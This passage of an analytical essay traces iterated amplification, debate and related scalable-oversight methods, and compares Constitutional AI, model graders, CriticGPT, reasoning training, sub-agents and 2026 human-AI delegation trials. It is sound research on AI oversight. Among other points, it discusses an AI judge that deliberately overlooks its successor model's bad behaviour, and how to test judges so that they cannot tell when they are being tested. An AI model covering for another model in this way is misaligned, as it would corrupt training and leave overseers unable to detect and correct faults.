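The main objection to the staffing explanation is that capable people kept working on the same problem. Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team, had his own programme, *recursive reward modeling*, in which models trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones. Christiano grouped it with amplification and debate as methods that depend on breaking tasks down.

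For more than three years after Christiano left, OpenAI still had a senior researcher, Leike, with a closely related programme. Under Leike, the team published both the book trial and the study of critiques. He stayed until May 2024, according to *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024). Beth Barnes, who had run the debate trials with people, was also still at OpenAI when Filan (2021) interviewed her that April.

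In July 2022, Filan asked Irving, who led the scalable alignment team at DeepMind, what had happened to debate. Irving replied, "I'm still doing that stuff." He had not yet built the full system, with long debates over many rounds, but his team had worked on parts of it, including GopherCite, a model that supports its claims with quotations. In a debate, a line of argument could end in such a quotation, which people could check.

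Anthropic's researchers ran the 2022 experiment in which people answered hard questions with an unreliable assistant. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described a plan to have AI systems debate each other before a human judge. He credited a collaborator at Anthropic with writing up the plan and traced the idea to the 2018 debate paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei.

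A lack of money doesn't seem to have stopped these people either. Irving became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and later co-founded Resolution, a research organisation whose six initial areas include scalable oversight. Irving has announced a $160 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. The grant came far too late to affect what happened in 2021, but it shows that a leading advocate could still attract support.

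This objection doesn't rule out a weaker version of the staffing explanation. Irving preferred debate and Leike preferred recursive reward modelling, so the person most attached to amplification was gone once Christiano left. This could explain why researchers stopped using the name, but it doesn't explain why the related methods also took so long.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

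Up to 2022, the record fits weak models better than staffing as an explanation. If weak models were the problem, a committed team at any company should fail with small models and do better with large ones. A staffing problem should instead stop work where the advocates leave and allow progress where they go. Irving had a team at DeepMind and still hadn't built full debates, while OpenAI got better results with stronger models after Christiano had left.

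The later evidence is harder to interpret. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that models could manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy dropped sharply, whereas people can debate for hours. In the same interview, he called that summer's models "incredibly good at software engineering". Long debates may need even more capable models. But better models won't be enough if Irving is right that arguments with flaws nobody can find could defeat amplification as well as debate. He knew of no good solution to this problem.

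The two explanations may also be connected, since people tend to leave projects that aren't working. The only reason Christiano gave for leaving was to return to theory, but weak models would have made amplification experiments discouraging for anyone. We can't tell from the timing of the departures which problem came first.

Researchers could test the capability explanation more directly by giving the same trained overseers the same questions at three model sizes. The overseers would work with copies of a model the size of Curie, then of models ten and a hundred times larger. At each size, the researchers would check whether an overseer with several copies beats a single copy, then train the model on the assisted answers and see whether a second round improves the answers further. The models would have to match those of 2020 in training as well as size, because a small model from 2026 may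 be far more capable than Curie was.

If the gain appeared only near a hundred times Curie's size, Christiano's correction would look about right. If it appeared at Curie's size, OpenAI had a good enough model in 2020 but had not found the right procedure, and more staff might have found it. OpenAI's internal plans from 2021 might show whether Leike's team wanted to build a successor to the book trial but lacked the people, or tried one and gave up because the results were poor.

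## Whether amplification entered practice under other names

Developers may have adopted amplification without using the name. They now use models to evaluate other models' answers during training, and agents delegate parts of a task to copies of themselves. Both practices somewhat resemble the 2018 method, but whether they count as amplification depends on which parts of that method are essential.

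### Five tests

Iterated amplification, as Christiano and colleagues described it, has five features that can serve as tests:

- Assisted overseer: the training signal comes from a person, or something standing in for one, who has help from copies of the model.
- Decomposition: the overseer splits the task into subquestions and combines the replies.
- Training: the model learns from the assisted answers or judgements, so that it can do as well without the help.
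- Repetition: copies of the improved model help the overseer in the next round.
- No outside score: only the assisted overseer determines what a good answer is.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) covers the first four tests in its outline of the method. The fifth, about outside scores, comes from Christiano and colleagues, who contrasted amplification with expert iteration, which has an external objective. OpenAI's 2021 book-summarising trial nearly passed all five tests, but it stayed in research.

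None of the methods in the table passes every test, and several entries are judgement calls.

| Method | Assisted overseer | Decomposition | Training | Repetition | No outside score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Model graders with written criteria | Partly | Partly | Yes | Possible | Yes |
| CriticGPT | Yes | No | Planned | Not shown | Yes |
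| Reasoning trained on checkable answers | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sub-agents at run time | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### Written principles in place of a person

Anthropic developed Constitutional AI to train a harmless assistant without asking people which answers are harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a model already trained with RLHF to be helpful and gave it a list of written principles.

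In the supervised phase, the model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer using the principles, and rewrites it. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning phase, a model picks the better of two answers from the fine-tuned model. These choices replace the human comparisons of harmlessness that RLHF would use.

If a user asks how to make a colleague look incompetent, the model might first list some tricks. It might then write a critique noting that the tricks would hurt someone who has done nothing wrong, and revise its answer to suggest raising the problem with the colleague instead. After training on many such revisions, the model should give the better answer directly. This is distillation in the 2018 sense, because the model learns to do in one step what had taken it three.

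Bai and colleagues found that having the model write a critique before revising its answer reduced harmfulness more than asking directly for a revision, and that further rounds of critique and revision reduced it further. This is useful evidence for assisted answers, though only on harmlessness, because Saunders and colleagues had struggled to show that critiques improved revisions of summaries. When crowdworkers compared the finished models, training on the AI's judgements of harmlessness did at least as well as training on human judgements.

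The method also seems to need a large model. The researchers gave models of various sizes 438 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was more helpful, honest and harmless. From the trend, they expected models above 52 billion parameters to compete with reward models trained on human feedback. This fits the view that the models of 2018 and 2019 were too weak to help much with oversight.

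The overseer is the most doubtful part of the comparison. In its announcement of *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic wrote that the only human oversight came from the list of principles, meaning oversight of harmful outputs. In amplification, a network also answers most questions in the person's place, but she keeps showing it how she would handle particular ones. The critic in Constitutional AI has only the principles and whatever understanding of them it gained in earlier training, so if it misreads one, no person corrects it by example.

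Critique and revision only partly meet the other criteria. They are separate steps, but the model doesn't split the user's question into smaller ones. The model can revise an answer several times, but it stays the same throughout, whereas amplification uses an improved model for each round.

Anthropic has used Constitutional AI on released models, so the method was adopted, whether or not it counts as amplification. *Claude's Constitution* describes AI feedback based on written principles as part of how the company trains Claude, and cites the time and resources needed to review outputs as one reason for using it. The company's May 2025 system card still listed Constitutional AI alongside human feedback.

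### Graders and their criteria

Constitutional AI is an early example of a broader practice in which developers give a model a question, an answer and written criteria, then use its judgement in training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, notes that models have become good enough for developers to simply prompt one for such judgements instead of training a separate reward model.

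OpenAI has a related method called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety specifications before it answers. The company said in December 2024 that it had used the method to train its o-series reasoning models, and that a grader with access to the specifications scored the answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek similarly used one of its own models to judge helpfulness.

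Written criteria split a judgement into smaller ones. A grader can check a legal summary against ten requirements and report how many it meets, which is easier than deciding how good the summary is overall. But somebody has to choose the requirements before seeing the answer, whereas an overseer in amplification can read the answer, notice something odd and ask about it.

The criteria can also be very brief. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic tested whether a model could learn general ethical behaviour from a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". With an instruction this short, the model supplies almost all the judgement about particular cases.

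Graders could pass the repetition test across generations of models. Shah and colleagues describe *bootstrapping*, in which a developer uses its previous, already aligned model to judge the new one. If the new model later judges its successor, the process resembles amplification with one round per release. It also has a similar weakness, because a fault in one judge can pass to the next.

Shah and colleagues also consider a judge that deliberately overlooks its successor's bad behaviour. They point out that it would have to do so very consistently, since flagging even half of the cases would probably still train the behaviour away. They recommend testing judges on bad examples made by slightly altering real ones, so that the judge can't tell when it is being tested.

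### A critic for the rater

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that writes critiques of ChatGPT's code but leaves the rating to humans. People who reviewed code with its help outperformed people without help 60% of the time. If the critiques had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%, so they helped, but only modestly.

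A rater with CriticGPT is an amplified overseer in a fairly literal sense, since CriticGPT was built on GPT-4, which also powered ChatGPT at the time. CriticGPT helps by drawing her attention to a small part of a large output. Shah and colleagues give the example of a contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check all of it, but they could quickly judge a few lines that a second model had flagged as a mistake.

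This serves some of the purpose of decomposition, but the critic chooses what to examine, and the rater doesn't divide the task or combine answers to its parts. If the critic finds nothing, the contract may still be faulty, and the rater has no set of checked parts to rely on.

In June 2024, OpenAI said it was "beginning the work to integrate" models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling. If it finished that work, the assisted judgements would have trained later models, so CriticGPT would pass the training test. The announcement is evidence of a plan, but it doesn't show that assisted rating became routine.

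### Reasoning and delegation

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 learn from a program's check of the final answer. Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, and the improved model then tries more problems. Like amplification, this process trains the model repeatedly, but the program's check defines success and no overseer judges the reasoning.

Training a model to make better use of intermediate steps reverses the aim of distillation, because the model still writes those steps out when it answers a question. Expert iteration, where the result of a game corrects the learner, is a closer precedent than iterated amplification.

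The check also limits this training to tasks for which people can design a verifier, as Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*. They list AI feedback and recursive decomposition as separate lines of research for cases where people can't supply reliable supervision themselves. Amplification was meant for tasks like designing a transit plan, which no existing program can verify.

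A variant called *process supervision* comes closer to amplification. In it, a developer gives feedback on every step of the model's reasoning as well as, or instead of, the final result. If people give the feedback, they judge small pieces of a large answer, as in Ought's experiments. But the model divides the answer into steps, and the people don't necessarily have copies of the model to help them.

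Agents that delegate are easier to mistake for amplification because they divide work in a similar way. A lead agent breaks a job into parts, starts other agents to work on them, and combines what they return. Anthropic described this design in June 2025 for Claude's Research feature, where a lead agent plans the search and several sub-agents look for information at the same time. If a person replaced the lead agent, the arrangement would be close to the amplified overseer of 2018.

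*Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) surveys many ways of getting better answers by splitting problems at run time. These methods lack the distillation step of iterated amplification, since they all leave the main model's parameters unchanged. In Branch-Solve-Merge, for example, the model divides a task into parallel subproblems and merges the partial solutions. The merged answer may be better, but the model isn't trained on it and will have to divide the next task too.

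A developer could add the missing step by fine-tuning the model on the combined answers. But a model would still fill the overseer's role, and Yang and colleagues warn that models may skip necessary subtasks or add irrelevant ones. In ordinary use, such an error spoils one answer, but a model trained on that answer could learn to repeat the error without showing the steps that would reveal it.

### Amplified oversight at Google DeepMind

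Google DeepMind's term *amplified oversight* covers a wider family of methods than iterated amplification, the 2018 method its name recalls. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-AI Complementarity* that "scalable oversight" can also mean checking many outputs, so the new term clarifies that the aim is to extend what people can judge.

Shah and colleagues' ideal is for human feedback on a single output to be as good as if the person understood all the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited time to reflect. An AI can help by revealing those reasons, for instance by pointing out flaws in an answer. People stay involved in training, evaluation and monitoring, although they may delegate some judgements as they come to trust the system.

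Shah and colleagues' plan gives iterated amplification only a few lines. They describe it as building up a training signal by combining answers to easier subquestions, and note that the human has to do the combining at first. For recursive reward modelling, they see the difficulty as deciding which simpler problems the helper agents should learn to solve.

They planned to concentrate on debate instead, partly because its theory is better developed. RLHF relies on answers being easier to check than to produce. This corresponds to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In a debate between two ideal debaters, a judge with limited computing power could settle problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is thought to be much larger. The judge follows only one line through a huge tree of possible arguments, which the debaters choose knowing the rest of the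 tree. Researchers can study such claims before superhuman systems exist.

The experiments that Shah and colleagues review are less encouraging. Debate helped in some studies where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did no better than asking the weaker judge model directly. In another study, training the debaters against each other improved the judge's accuracy by only about 4%.

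They also identify a practical difficulty that applies to amplification. Experimental tasks need to be hard enough that RLHF doesn't already handle them well, but simple enough that current models can perform their roles and training can get started. The range of suitable tasks shifts as models improve. This may help explain why an assisted method can keep looking promising in principle while ordinary RLHF keeps doing better in the comparisons that researchers are able to run.

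### Trials of decomposed assistance in 2026

Recent trials have tested something closer to the original idea, with people and capable models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure called *subtask delegation*. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered them and gave each answer a confidence score. People supplied answers when the score was below 0.8, and the model combined the subtask answers into a final answer. The trial used 191 questions on which the model was unsure, chosen from eight collections.

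Delegation raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages, 18 on a very hard academic exam and 10 on fact-finding questions. It made no difference on three collections about detecting deception, and it lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Each figure comes from few questions, because the team used only the least certain tenth of most collections, or about 15 questions for GPQA Diamond.

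The best result is also less relevant to amplification than it looks. People handled only 0.5% of the subtasks on the long passages, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from the model answering its own subquestions.

The failure on deception is more instructive because splitting the task removed the question people were supposed to judge. Given a conversation in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously while offering gardening advice, the model produced only subtasks about gardening. The people answering them were never asked whether the AI was being deceptive.

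Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a revised version in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, with 416 raters and 3,957 items from eight collections, including unsafe plans by AI agents, deceptive behaviour and factual questions. Google's Gemini now had to state the overall objective and explain how each subtask related to it. It filled in an answer where it was confident, and the rater could edit that answer. It could split unresolved subtasks again, and the rater reviewed the final response.

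Three raters judged each item, and the researchers took the most common answer as the committee's verdict:

| Items | Without help | With subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% correct | 64.5% correct |
| Items that Gemini alone got wrong | 36.2% correct | 21.8% correct |

Committees with help were slightly more accurate overall, but much less accurate on the items Gemini got wrong, where human judgement was most useful. Of the roughly 1,450 items that Gemini alone got wrong, committees without help got about 525 right and those with help about 315. On the items Gemini got right, committees with help gave about 290 more correct answers than those without, which more than made up for the loss. Raters with help had mostly moved towards the model's answers, whether those were right or wrong.

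The assisted verdicts would be a poor starting point for amplification. Gemini's own answers were about 63.4% accurate, and the verdicts were only about one percentage point more accurate. A model trained on them would also see fewer corrections of its mistakes. This is an inference, because Shi and colleagues did not train a model on the verdicts.

The paper presents the figures as observational comparisons and doesn't claim that the assistance caused the differences. On two of the collections, the assistant had no search tool, while the standalone model did. The raters often had little left to do. On questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions had no blank subtasks. Christiano's overseer was supposed to choose the questions and weigh the replies, whereas these raters mostly reviewed finished work.

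It may be possible to give raters AI help while getting them to defer to it less. Shi and colleagues point to an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice.

Even without deference, smaller checks don't always make an overseer more reliable. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person who questions a model about its argument piece by piece. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail and leaves less effort for every check. Suppose someone can check a whole argument correctly 70% of the time. If she splits it into five independent checks and gets each right 95% of the time, she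 gets all five right 77% of the time, which is an improvement. If she gets each right only 90% of the time, she gets all five right 59% of the time, which is worse than checking the argument as a whole.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, obtained better results by using decomposition to find out what a person wants. A user who asks for a recipe-sharing website, for example, may not know how to specify one. The system divides the job into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options, or to answer "don't care" or "don't know". It updates the remaining questions after each set of answers, then writes a requirements document.

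The researchers tested this on 37 websites and measured how many of the intended requirements each document met. With GPT-5, the score was 0.670, compared with 0.503 after an ordinary conversation and 0.481 from OpenAI's coding tool Codex without any conversation. Their headline improvement of 54% comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 0.359 after an ordinary conversation to 0.554. Google's coding tool scored 0.464 with the same model and no conversation, so the gain over that baseline was about 19%.

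In the main tests, one language model played the user and another judged the documents. The simulated user could consult the complete list of requirements, while a real user may not know what she wants until she sees it. The team did check its simulation against real users, and human judges also preferred the resulting websites.

Zhou and colleagues cite the 2018 paper as an inspiration, and they also report training the system by reinforcement learning on users' feedback. Their system reverses the roles in amplification, where a person asks questions and copies of the model answer them. This suits questions about the person's own preferences, but it helps less with a question about particle physics, because the person may not know the answer to any part of it.

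### Partial adoption or resemblance

The case that developers partly adopted amplification rests on who was involved and what they said they were doing. Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded, introduced Constitutional AI by saying that as AI systems improved, it wanted to "enlist their help to supervise other AIs". Christiano had used almost the same words in 2016. Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI, co-wrote the technical paper on CriticGPT, which continued his team's earlier study of critiques. Shi and colleagues list both Constitutional AI and iterated amplification as mechanisms of amplified oversight.

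Automating the overseer may also be consistent with the original plan. Christiano and colleagues trained a network to imitate the overseer from the start, and expected that a sophisticated model might one day choose the subquestions.

The other reading is that similar problems led to similar solutions. Yang and colleagues connect run-time decomposition with divide-and-conquer, a standard computer science technique much older than language models. An engineer whose agent can't finish a large job in one go will think of giving parts of it to other agents, and needs no theory of alignment to do so. Training on checkable answers also developed independently in reinforcement learning, and it depends on the outside score that amplification was meant to do without.

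AI feedback and critiques seem better described as partial adoptions of amplification, and sub-agents and reasoning training as methods that resemble it. Even the methods that plausibly descend from amplification kept only the idea that AI should help to judge AI. Amplification was also supposed to keep human judgement in the answers to hard questions by having a person work on parts of each question. Constitutional AI moves most of that judgement into principles written beforehand, and with CriticGPT the rater judges an answer that nobody has broken into parts.

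Developers publish little about how they train their current models, so a developer could be using the full method without announcing it. The DeepMind plan makes this less likely for at least one large developer, because Shah and colleagues wrote there in April 2025 that successful demonstrations of amplified oversight on real tasks "could pave the way for its widespread adoption".
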